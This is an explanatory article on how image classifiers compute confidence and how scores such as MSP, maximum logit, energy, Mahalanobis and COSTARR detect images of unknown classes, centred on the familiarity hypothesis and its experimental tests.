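# What an image classifier's confidence shows about familiar and novel images

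## What do "confidence" and "novel image" mean for a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, by adjusting them on a large collection of labelled pictures. The best-known collection, ImageNet, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10, a much smaller collection that researchers use for quick experiments, has ten classes and pictures only 32 pixels on a side. Along with the label, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence.

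A classifier's confidence is usually highest on pictures that resemble its training pictures. We need to know how confidence is calculated and what "unfamiliar" means before concluding that the classifier recognises such pictures well, or that its confidence will drop on unfamiliar ones. "Unfamiliar" can describe two situations that call for opposite responses.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Each layer of the network combines the numbers it receives into new ones for the next layer. The layer just before the final classification step typically produces several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Each of these is a *feature*, the activation of one unit, and it is high when the image contains the pattern that unit responds to. The patterns emerge in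 training rather than being picked by hand, and a unit may respond to pointed ears, the weave of a carpet, or something English has no word for.

The classification layer then turns the features into one score per class, the *logit*. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, write $f(x)$ for the list of features of image $x$, and give each class $c$ its own list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$. The logit is then

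$$z_c = w_c^\top f(x) + b_c$$

The classifier computes the score for a class by multiplying each feature by its weight for that class, adding up the products, and adding the constant. A feature with a large positive weight for "cat" counts as evidence for a cat.

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

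The results are all positive and add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability, $\max_c p_c$. Researchers call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP.

An invented classifier with only three features is small enough to work through by hand. Image A is a photograph of a cat. Image B shows a wall of triangular tiles, which activate the unit that responds to pointed ears.

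| Feature | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Weight for truck | Value in image A | Value in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Outline of a solid object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Constant | −4 | −2 | −3 | | |

For the cat photograph, the cat logit is 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 − 4 = 6, the dog logit is 4 − 2 = 2, and the truck logit is 4 − 3 = 1. Softmax gives a cat probability of $e^6 / (e^6 + e^2 + e^1)$, about 403.4 / 413.5, or 0.976. For the tiles, the same calculation gives logits of 2, −2 and −3, and a cat probability of about 7.39 / 7.57, also 0.976.

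The classifier is exactly as confident about the wall as about the cat. All three of the wall's logits are 4 lower than the cat's, and changing every logit by the same amount multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Confidence therefore measures how far one class beats the others, not how much evidence there is for the winner. The outline feature, with its equal weights for all classes, is contrived, but any difference between two images that changes every logit by the same amount also has no effect on confidence.

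The exponential in softmax also makes confidence rise quickly. With two classes, a lead of 1 in the logits gives a confidence of 0.73, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, identify this fast growth as a source of misleadingly high confidence. They fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 91%.

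Confidence can also be misleadingly low. If the logits are 6, 6 and 1, the evidence for the leading class is as strong as it was for the cat, but confidence falls to just under 0.5 because two classes share the lead. This happens often with large label lists. ImageNet has many classes that look alike, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) observe in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a classifier may spread its probability over several of them when the picture is ordinary and only the exact class is hard to determine.

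### Scores that keep the level of the evidence

Several alternatives to MSP are meant to recover information that softmax discards, and all of them work on a trained classifier without retraining. In the table, $\mu_c$ is the average feature list of the training images of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which summarizes how the features vary, individually and together, around those averages.

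| Score | Formula | What it uses | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | $\max_c p_c$ | The lead of the top class over the rest | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_c z_c$ | The level of the top logit alone | 6 | 2 |
| Energy | $-\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$ | The level of all logits together, mostly the largest | −6.02 | −2.02 |
| Mahalanobis | $\max_c -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$ | The distance from the features to the nearest class average | 0 | −16 |

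Energy runs the opposite way from the others: lower values mean a more familiar image, so in practice people flip its sign. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for MSP and derived a short identity that ties the two together:

$$\log(\text{MSP}) = \text{energy} + \text{maximum logit}$$

For the cat this is −6.02 + 6, and for the tiles −2.02 + 2, so both come to about −0.02, the logarithm of 0.976. Energy and maximum logit each differ by 4 between the two images, but the differences cancel when they are added to give MSP. Liu and colleagues show the same effect with two real photographs and a network trained on CIFAR-10. One is a CIFAR-10 test image, and the other is a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies, with the sign flipped, were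 11.19 and 7.11. One hand-picked pair doesn't establish how reliably the gap appears, but it does show that the effect isn't limited to the invented example.

Relying on the level of the logits is complicated because the usual training loss doesn't fix that level directly. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit of an image doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of the loss that training still tends to push energy down on the training images. That makes a useful level a by-product of training, so experiments are needed to measure how useful it is.

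The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced, uses the features instead of the logits. It is minus the squared distance between an image's features and the average of the nearest class, measured in units of the training images' spread. A given deviation therefore adds more to the distance in directions where the training images vary less. For the table, suppose the training cats average 2 on pointed ears, 0 on wheels and 4 on outline, and that the features vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The cat photograph matches this average exactly, so its score is 0. The tiles differ from it by 4 on outline, so their score is −16. The dog and truck averages are further from the tiles, if they lie where the weights suggest. Lee and colleagues use one shared covariance for all classes, and their full method also combines distances from several layers, but this example needs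 only the last layer.

None of the four scores can reflect anything about an image that the features leave out. If the tiles had also activated the outline unit, all three features would match the cat's, and so would all four scores.

### What calibration promises

A confidence of 0.976 invites a simple reading: of a thousand predictions with that number attached, about 976 should be correct. A classifier is *calibrated* when this reading holds at every level of confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at 0.8, of which 80 should be right, and state the condition as

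$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability runs over a joint distribution of images and labels, and that qualification matters more than it looks.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs, each with a confidence of 0.9. It labels all 60 daytime photographs correctly, and 30 of the 40 night-time ones. Since 90 of the 100 labels are correct, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on this mixture. If the camera is then moved to a place where it is always dark, the same classifier still gives each night photograph a confidence of 0.9, but only 75% of the labels are correct. Calibration therefore depends on the population of images as well as the classifier. Because it is an average over that population, it does not show that the confidence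 is right for any particular subgroup or image.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. For example, a classifier that is right on 76% of images is perfectly calibrated if it outputs 0.76 for every image.

The common measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

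$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose one bin holds 600 of 1,000 predictions, with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and a second bin holds the other 400, with a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Because the ECE uses the absolute difference for each bin, overconfidence in one bin does not offset underconfidence in another, but the two do offset each other within a bin. This is one reason the result depends on where the bins begin and end. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) stress this weakness and the ECE's sensitivity to small test sets.

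In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that small neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deeper and more accurate networks of their day were not. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a much older and less accurate network. The error was mostly overconfidence, with average confidence well above accuracy. Their explanation was that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by making those correct predictions more extreme. They also found that greater depth and width, less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalization (a rescaling step between layers) were associated with worse calibration, though they did not claim to have shown causes.

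They also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant $T$ before applying softmax. An engineer picks $T$ using held-out images. This reduced the ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. It doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Temperature scaling corrects confidence on average, but it doesn't make the two images in the invented example any easier to tell apart. With $T = 2$, the confidence for both the cat photograph and the tiled wall drops from 0.976 to 0.82.

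The view that neural networks are overconfident is now partly out of date. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) recount that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found newer designs, such as vision transformers, improving in both accuracy and calibration. Their own paper, *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three designs that they count as current, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones on ImageNet, and found that the current ones were *under*confident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of these images correctly, with an ECE of 0.094. If it was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a smaller ECE, 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the older transformer's to 0.021.

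Hekler and colleagues tested only six models and did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. The pattern also did not hold when they retrained several of the designs on four sets of medical images. A broader comparison by Roschewitz and colleagues, with 420 trained models and eight tasks, found that classifiers built on top of large pretrained networks were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. These results make it hard to generalize about whether classifiers are too confident on familiar images, because the direction of the error varies with the training recipe and the subject matter. On familiar images, one fitted constant removes much of the error, but the night-time camera example gives a reason to doubt that this correction would still work if the images changed.

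### Two ways for an image to be novel

Researchers call an image *in-distribution* (ID) when it comes from the same source as the training images and shows one of the same classes. An image from a different source is *out-of-distribution* (OOD). This term covers two cases, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, separate by whether the image still shows one of the training classes.

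Under *covariate shift*, an image belongs to a known class, but its appearance or surroundings differ from those in the training images. For example, if the cat, dog and truck classifier is given a cartoon of a cat, the correct answer is still "cat", and the classifier doesn't need to do anything more than give that answer.

Under *semantic shift*, the object belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as an airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats, dogs and trucks. The correct response would be "none of these", but the classifier has no such output. Its softmax probabilities must add up to 1 over the three known classes, so it labels the airplane as whichever of them gets the highest probability.

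Semantic shift comes in degrees. For this classifier, a fox is a *near* OOD object because it looks much like a cat or a dog, and an airplane is a *far* one. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses two collections of unknown classes that look similar to the known ones as near OOD, and close-up photographs of textures, among others, as far OOD. The boundary between semantic and covariate shift depends partly on the label list, which determines whether a wolf counts as an unknown class or an odd-looking dog. A single picture can also show both kinds of shift, as a cartoon of an airplane does.

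To let a classifier answer "none of these," engineers add a rule that computes one of the scores, accepts the image as ID if the score reaches a threshold, and rejects it otherwise. This is called OOD detection, or open-set recognition when the system must also label the images it accepts. Such a rule has trouble handling both kinds of novelty correctly. If the score drops for anything unusual, the rule will reject the airplane, but it will also reject the cartoon cat, which the classifier may well have labeled correctly. If the score stays high for cartoon cats, as it should under covariate shift, the rule may also accept the airplane.

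Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that the scores do not measure whether an image belongs to the training distribution. MSP and similar scores measure how uncertain the classifier is between known labels, and the Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. If an airplane has some pattern that separates cats from dogs, a cat-dog classifier can label it confidently and place its features close to those of the training images. Finding out how often this happens in practice takes experiments and a standard to measure against.

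### Measuring detection with AUROC and FPR95

Suppose a classifier gives five in-distribution images the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four images of unknown classes the scores 0.98, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40. No threshold separates the two groups.

AUROC summarises how well the scores rank ID images above OOD images. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted, over all thresholds. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that it is also the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. The five ID images and four OOD images here form 20 pairs. The OOD image at 0.98 scores below one ID image, the one at 0.80 scores below four, and the other two score below all five. The ID image therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

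FPR95 uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of ID images pass. It is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better. With only five ID images, all five must pass to reach 95%, which puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the four OOD images score above that, so the FPR95 is 50%.

AUROC and FPR95 can respond quite differently to the same change in scores. Raising just the lowest ID score, from 0.60 to 0.85, increases the AUROC only from 0.75 to 0.80 but halves the FPR95 to 25%. A few hard, low-scoring ID images can almost entirely determine the FPR95.

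AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. For example, the digit classifier gave random noise a mean confidence of 91%, which is absurd as a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel still report a fairly good AUROC of 0.90 for telling that noise from real digits, because the digits mostly scored even higher.

Neither measure depends on how common novel images are, but their frequency matters in deployment. At an FPR95 of 50%, a classifier that receives 1,000 ID images and 10 unknown objects accepts 950 of the ID images and 5 of the unknowns, so about one in 190 accepted images is unknown. With 1,000 unknown objects instead of 10, more than a third of the accepted images are unknown. FPR95 can exceed 50% on hard tests. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which builds a benchmark from ImageNet's validation images, reports that the best combination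 among 30 classifiers and 21 scores still accepts 64.4% of the benchmark's OOD images.

### Three claims inside one number

People who take high confidence on familiar images as a sign that a classifier "knows" its classes are usually making three claims. The first is that the confidence rests on features the network learned from its training images. The second is that those features define the class. The third is that the classifier will handle novelty, both by labelling a known class correctly when it looks different and by detecting when an object belongs to no known class.

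These claims need separate evidence, because confidence can rest entirely on learned features even when the other two claims are false. Suppose a classifier sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds, and nearly every waterbird in its training set has water behind it. Training may well produce a feature that responds to water and give it a large weight. On test photographs with the same backgrounds, the classifier is accurate and confident, and it can be well calibrated. But water is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without defining the class. The classifier may label a landbird beside a lake as a waterbird, which is a failure under covariate shift. It may also label a rowing boat on the lake as a waterbird, which is a failure under semantic shift.

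Replacing the shortcut with a better feature would not necessarily fix both failures. Suppose the classifier relied on webbed feet and a broad, flat bill, which belong to the bird rather than the scenery. It would now label a duck on dry land correctly, but it could still mistake a platypus for a duck, because a platypus has both features.

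## Does high confidence come from features learned on the training images?

In one sense, high confidence must come from learned features, because a classifier computes its logits from its features and training sets the weights that produce them. This doesn't explain why confidence is usually lower on unfamiliar objects. Some units might respond to strange shapes or textures and lower the score of every known class. Alternatively, no unit might respond to the strange parts, and the scores might fall only because patterns from the training images are missing.

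In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer argued that missing patterns explain most of the effect, a claim they called the *familiarity hypothesis*. It concerns objects of unknown classes (semantic shift) and one score, the maximum logit. Vaze, Han and colleagues had concluded in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022) that this simple score, taken from a well-trained classifier, detects unknown classes about as well as methods designed for the purpose. Dietterich and Guyer wanted to explain why it works.

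### How a missing feature lowers the score

The invented classifier for cats, dogs and trucks has three features: pointed ears, wheels, and the outline of a solid object. For the cat photograph, these features had values of 2, 0 and 4, which gave a maximum logit of 6 and a confidence of 0.976. If the classifier receives a photograph of an airplane in flight with its landing gear up, only the outline feature responds, with a value of 4. The logits are then 0 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, so the maximum logit is 2 and the confidence is 0.67.

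The wings have no effect on this result because no unit responds to them, even though they are the clearest sign that the object is not a cat, a dog or a truck. A fox with pointed ears would produce the same feature values as the cat, and therefore the same label and confidence.

Dietterich and Guyer describe the same process for real networks, which have hundreds of features. Many units have a positive activation when a pattern is present and zero activation when it is absent. An unknown object contains fewer of the patterns that count toward any known class, so it activates fewer features with positive weights, and the logits are lower, including the largest one.

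The hypothesis only partly applies to ordinary confidence (MSP). Softmax cancels any change that all the logits share, so MSP falls only when the leading class's logit drops more than the others, as it did for the airplane. The maximum logit detected unknown classes slightly better than MSP in Dietterich and Guyer's tests, but the two performed similarly enough that evidence about one is relevant to the other.

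If the hypothesis is right, classifiers should often make two kinds of mistakes. When a chair hides most of a dog's features, the classifier may treat the dog as unknown even though it was trained on dogs. When a dog sits beside a device that was absent from training, the dog's features keep the maximum logit high, so the classifier misses the device. For the second case, Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately.

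### Unknown objects activate fewer features, at least in small networks

The first evidence comes from the *feature norm*, which is the length of the feature list when we treat it as an arrow in space:

$$\|f(x)\| = \sqrt{\sum_j f_j(x)^2}$$

Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the four unknown classes had much smaller feature norms. Tack and colleagues had found the same thing in 2020 with a network that learned its features without class labels.

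A small norm could mean that all the features are slightly weaker, or that fewer of them are strongly active. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer trained their own network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted the features above various thresholds. Images of known classes had an average of about 10 features above a threshold of 1, compared with about 6 for images of unknown classes. The known classes had the higher count at every threshold except the very lowest.

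A likely reason is that a classifier can lower its training loss by producing large features for the training images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) explains that this works because a logit is a product of features and weights. Nothing in training does the same for objects it leaves out, but those objects can still activate the units, and the paper cites earlier work in which meaningless images did so.

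Experiments on larger networks conflict with the CIFAR-10 results. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that natural photographs of unknown classes tend to have larger norms than ImageNet photographs. According to *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026), the designers of the detection method PostMax observed the same thing. PostMax relies on this difference when it divides the maximum logit by the norm, which lowers the scores of images with large norms. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the conflicting reports and finds no consistent pattern. Some known classes have smaller norms than the unknown images, and others have larger ones.

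This conflict weakens the evidence from norms but doesn't refute the hypothesis. The norm includes every feature, even those that don't count toward the class the classifier picks. An unknown object may activate many features and still lack the combination that would produce a high logit for any one class. To test the hypothesis properly, we have to look at which features are missing and what weights they have.

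### Blurring the object to find its features

A feature that is weaker on unknown objects might respond to the object or to its surroundings. Dietterich and Guyer separated the two using the PASCAL VOC segmentation images, photographs in which annotators have marked which pixels belong to each object. They kept only photographs with a single object, and left out people and chairs, which often appear alongside other things. This left only 3,794 images, so they added 295,434 from ImageNet, combining its classes to match where needed. For example, they merged its dog breeds into one dog class.

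They dropped three more classes that had no ImageNet match, which left fifteen. They randomly chose eight as the known classes: airplane, bicycle, bird, boat, dining table, dog, potted plant and train. The other seven were the unknown classes: bottle, bus, car, cat, motorbike, sofa and TV monitor.

After training a classifier on the eight known classes, the researchers copied each test photograph of a known class and strongly blurred the object in the copy, leaving the background untouched. They ran both versions through the classifier and subtracted each feature's value on the copy from its value on the original. A feature whose value changes must depend at least partly on the object.

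They then averaged these differences over all photographs of a class. They called a feature a *presence feature* for the class if blurring lowered its average activation by more than 0.02, and an *absence feature* if blurring raised it by more than 0.02. An absence feature is more active when a pattern is missing. A network can compute one by subtracting the pattern's activation from a large constant.

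A feature's effect on the logit also depends on its weight for the class, so there are four types. The last column shows each type's effect in image 838, a photograph of an unknown object.

| Feature type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Logit when the object is blurred | Drop in the logit for image 838 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls | 6.232 |
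| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls | 1.114 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises | 0.130 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises | 0.050 |

The figures in the last column compare the photograph with the average known image of the class that the classifier assigned. Each feature contributes its activation times its weight to that class's logit, so its share of the drop is

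$$\delta_j = \overline{w_{c,j}\, f_j} - w_{c,j}\, f_j(x)$$

where the bar marks the average over known images of class $c$. Suppose a feature that responds to fur usually adds 0.9 to the dog logit, but adds only 0.2 for a photograph of a sofa. It then accounts for 0.7 of the drop. Adding up these amounts over all features of one type gives the figure in the table.

Image 838 had the lowest maximum logit of all the unknown-class images. The four figures add up to 7.526, and positive presence features account for 83% of that, so the score was low mainly because features that usually favour the class were weak. Greater activity in features that count against the class could have produced the same low score, but those features contributed much less. Some negative absence features lowered the logit, but many were less active than usual in this photograph, which raised it.

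Dietterich and Guyer repeated the calculation for all 857 unknown-class images because one extreme image can't establish a general pattern. Positive presence features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the maximum logit. The two types of absence features followed the same trend very weakly, and negative presence features contributed almost nothing.

In the unknown-class images with the highest logits, the effect of positive presence features changed sign, and these features contributed *more* to the logit than they did in an average photograph of the known class. The high scores therefore came from familiar features that were strongly active on objects the classifier had never been trained to label, rather than from errors in adding up weak evidence. This is plausible given the class lists, since cats have fur and four legs like dogs, and motorbikes have two wheels like bicycles.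 Dietterich and Guyer concluded that better detection would require more specific features that unknown objects do not activate.

### How far the blurring experiment goes

Blurring is an imperfect way to find the features that depend on an object. It leaves the object's outline intact, so a unit that responds only to the outline may not change and would look like a background feature. Blurring also adds a smooth patch to the image, so a unit that responds to smooth areas would become more active on the copy and count as an absence feature, even if it had nothing to do with the object's absence.

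The 0.02 cut-off matters less. It excludes features that blurring hardly changes, and Dietterich and Guyer report that setting it to zero did not affect their conclusions. The training loss doesn't change when every logit rises by the same amount, which makes it unclear what a "positive" weight means. To deal with this, they started training from small weights and used weight decay throughout, so each feature's weights across the classes added up to almost zero. A positive weight therefore marks a feature that favours a class relative to the others.

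A larger concern is that the maximum logit was poor at telling known from unknown classes on these images. Its AUROC was 0.671, so in about a third of random pairs of one known and one unknown object, the unknown object had the higher score. The decomposition explains where the scores come from, including those of the unknown objects that the detector missed. It can't show that unknown objects usually lack familiar features, because many of them had such features in this experiment.

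The experiment also used a single random division of 15 classes. All the networks in the paper were small by current standards and were trained from scratch. Many current classifiers instead start from large networks pretrained on much broader collections of images, so their features may respond to wings even if no known class has them.

### Three predictions and their tests

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions from the hypothesis. One was that the maximum logit would detect unknown classes better than the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average. The Mahalanobis score weights features by how much they vary over the whole training set, using the same weights for every class. The maximum logit uses separate weights for each class, so it depends on the features that training has made relevant to that class.

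They compared the two with MSP and with DICE, a method by Sun and Li that keeps the 10% of classification weights with the largest positive contributions and sets the rest to zero. The figures are AUROCs for telling known from unknown classes. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet. The two ImageNet rows use easier and harder sets of unknown classes that Vaze and colleagues selected.

| Training data | Known classes | Unknown classes | Maximum logit | MSP | DICE | Mahalanobis |
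|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 | 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

The maximum logit beat the Mahalanobis score by a wide margin in every row. This fits the hypothesis but isn't strong evidence for it. The Mahalanobis score also responds to missing familiar features, because their absence moves an image away from the class averages. It can also do badly for unrelated reasons, such as a poor estimate of how the features vary together. Other studies, with other networks and test images, rank the Mahalanobis score much higher.

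The DICE results may be more informative, although Dietterich and Guyer mention them mainly to point out that DICE brought little or no gain. DICE removes 90% of the weights, including every negative one, yet its AUROC is at most 0.043 lower than the maximum logit's. If AUROC depended heavily on features that count against a class, removing all of their weights should have lowered it more.

The two ImageNet rows need some caution because a later audit, cited by Rabinowitz and colleagues, found that more than 40% of the images in these unknown-class sets overlap with ImageNet's own classes. A classifier that gives those images a high score is recognising something it was trained on.

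#### Hiding a known object

The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look unknown. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred PASCAL photographs, treating the blur as an extreme form of occlusion. With unblurred photographs of both known and unknown classes, the AUROC was 0.671. When they blurred the known objects but not the unknown ones, it fell to 0.540 (95% confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571).

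The hypothesis predicts this result, but so would almost any account of image classification, since the blur removes most of what identifies the object. It is more surprising that 0.540 is still slightly above chance. A photograph of a heavily blurred object still scored higher than a sharp photograph of an unknown object a little more than half the time. The blurred photographs retained only the background and the object's outline, so these must have supported some of the score.

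Dietterich and Guyer also expected deliberate attacks to be easy, because an attacker only has to strengthen familiar features to hide an unknown object. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, confirmed that small, calculated changes to an image's pixels easily raise the maximum logit, though they tested only one small network on one dataset. They also found that raising every image's score did little to mix up known and unknown images, so such an attack works well only when the attacker knows which images show unknown objects.

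#### Training on classes that nobody needs

The third prediction is that training a classifier on *auxiliary* classes as well as the ones it needs to recognise should improve detection. If detection depends on the learned features, the extra classes should help by making those features richer. This is useful in practice because engineers often have labelled images of such classes.

Dietterich and Guyer picked 10 CIFAR-100 classes at random as known and another 10 as unknown. They trained one network on the 10 known classes alone and another on those 10 plus the remaining 80. They scored each image by its highest logit among the 10 known classes. Over five repetitions with different random choices, the AUROC averaged 0.757 for the networks trained on 10 classes and 0.886 for those trained on 90.

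The features also changed as expected. For each network, the researchers counted a feature as active on an image if its value was above the 60th percentile of all activations on known-class test images. In the network trained on 10 classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of these images, and none were active on fewer than 20%. The network trained on 90 classes had many more specialised features, including five active on at most 2% of the images. It also had 20 features active on at least 70%, which the researchers could not explain.

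Unknown objects still activated fewer features than known ones after auxiliary training. The experiment can't isolate the reason for the improvement, because the second network had nine times as many training images as well as nine times as many classes. The auxiliary classes also included relatives of some unknown ones, because CIFAR-100 has many groups of similar classes. An unknown animal might activate features that the network learned for an auxiliary animal, and those could count against the known classes. Detection would then rely partly on the presence of features, though these would still be learned features.

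*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) provides outside support for the familiarity hypothesis. It varied how much the unknown images had in common with the training images. For example, handwritten characters from other alphabets share more with a digit classifier's training images than random noise does, and a whole photograph shrunk to size keeps more of the structure familiar to a CIFAR-10 classifier than a small crop does. Unknown images were harder to detect when they had more in common with the training images. The paper presents this as agreement with the hypothesis, but a detector that responded to novel features would also detect noise and meaningless crops more easily.

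### Signs of novelty that the logit leaves out

The blurring experiment explains what raises and lowers the maximum logit, but the features may contain signs of novelty that never reach it. Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that this happens often, because the classification layer *attenuates* features that are irrelevant to a class, meaning that it reduces their contribution to almost nothing. Training gives many features a weight close to zero for any particular class, since a feature that identifies trucks doesn't help in scoring cats.

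Suppose the cat, dog and truck classifier is given an image of a pull-along toy with pointed ears and small wheels, with feature values of 2, 1 and 4. No real cat would activate the wheels unit, but wheels have a weight of 0 for cat, so the cat logit is 6 and is still the highest of the three. The maximum logit is therefore the same as for the cat photograph. MSP falls to 0.87 because the wheels raise the truck logit to 4, but that is still high confidence.

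Rabinowitz and colleagues propose an *attenuation hypothesis*: to recognise known classes and reject unknown ones, a system should use the features both before and after the classification weights have acted on them. Before weighting, they are the usual list $f(x)$. After weighting, they are the list $H_c(x)$, in which each feature is multiplied by its weight for class $c$ but the products are not yet added up. Their detection score, COSTARR, joins both lists into one, $C(x)$, for the class with the highest logit, and compares it with the average list $\mu$ of training images that the classifier labelled correctly as that class:

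$$S(x) = \lambda(x) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos(C(x), \mu)\bigr)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the maximum logit rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The cosine is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, and it falls when some features are unusually strong or weak relative to the rest. The wheels on the toy would therefore lower the score even though they leave the cat logit unchanged.

Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate the idea with one ImageNet class and a large network named Hiera-H. They compared 40 photographs of the class with the unknown objects that the network most confidently assigned to it. The unknown objects came from NINCO, a collection carefully built to exclude ImageNet's classes. The average logits were 8.959 for the known photographs and 8.143 for the unknown ones, so the two groups are hard to separate by logit. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647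 and 0.369. Because the researchers chose the most confident errors, these averages show what COSTARR can do in a hard case, not how well it works in general.

They tested five networks on four collections of unknown classes. They set the acceptance threshold in advance on separate images and measured overall accuracy on a mixture of known and unknown ones. COSTARR had the highest accuracy for every network and collection. With the Hiera-H network on the NINCO collection, for example, it scored 0.788, compared with 0.758 for PostMax, 0.744 for MSP and 0.723 for the maximum logit. PostMax, which assumes that unknown objects have larger norms, usually came second. But with ResNet-50, an older and smaller network, it scored 0.623 on NINCO, below the 0.675 of MSP.

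These results show that a classifier's features contain information about novelty that the maximum logit lacks. They are weaker evidence that attenuation is the reason. Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested each list of features on its own, using a measure that combines correct labelling of known images with rejection of unknown ones. With Hiera-H and NINCO, the unweighted features scored 0.809, the weighted features 0.807, and the full method 0.812, compared with 0.706 for the maximum logit.

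On this network, the weighted list did about as well as the unweighted one. It should have done much worse if small weights had removed the information, which suggests that most of the loss occurs when the classifier adds up the weighted features into a single number. ResNet-50 fits the attenuation hypothesis better, with 0.681 for the unweighted list and 0.365 for the weighted one. But these one-list versions also chose the class by similarity instead of by logit, so some of that gap may come from mislabelling known images.

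The maximum logit depends mainly on whether familiar features are present, as Dietterich and Guyer found. A better score, such as COSTARR, can also take into account whether familiar features appear in an unfamiliar combination, but it can only compare features that the network has.

### Features that the network never learned

No formula applied to the invented classifier's three features could recover the airplane's wings. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023) argue in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* that real networks have the same limitation and therefore miss novel objects when the novelty is in patterns that the features do not represent.

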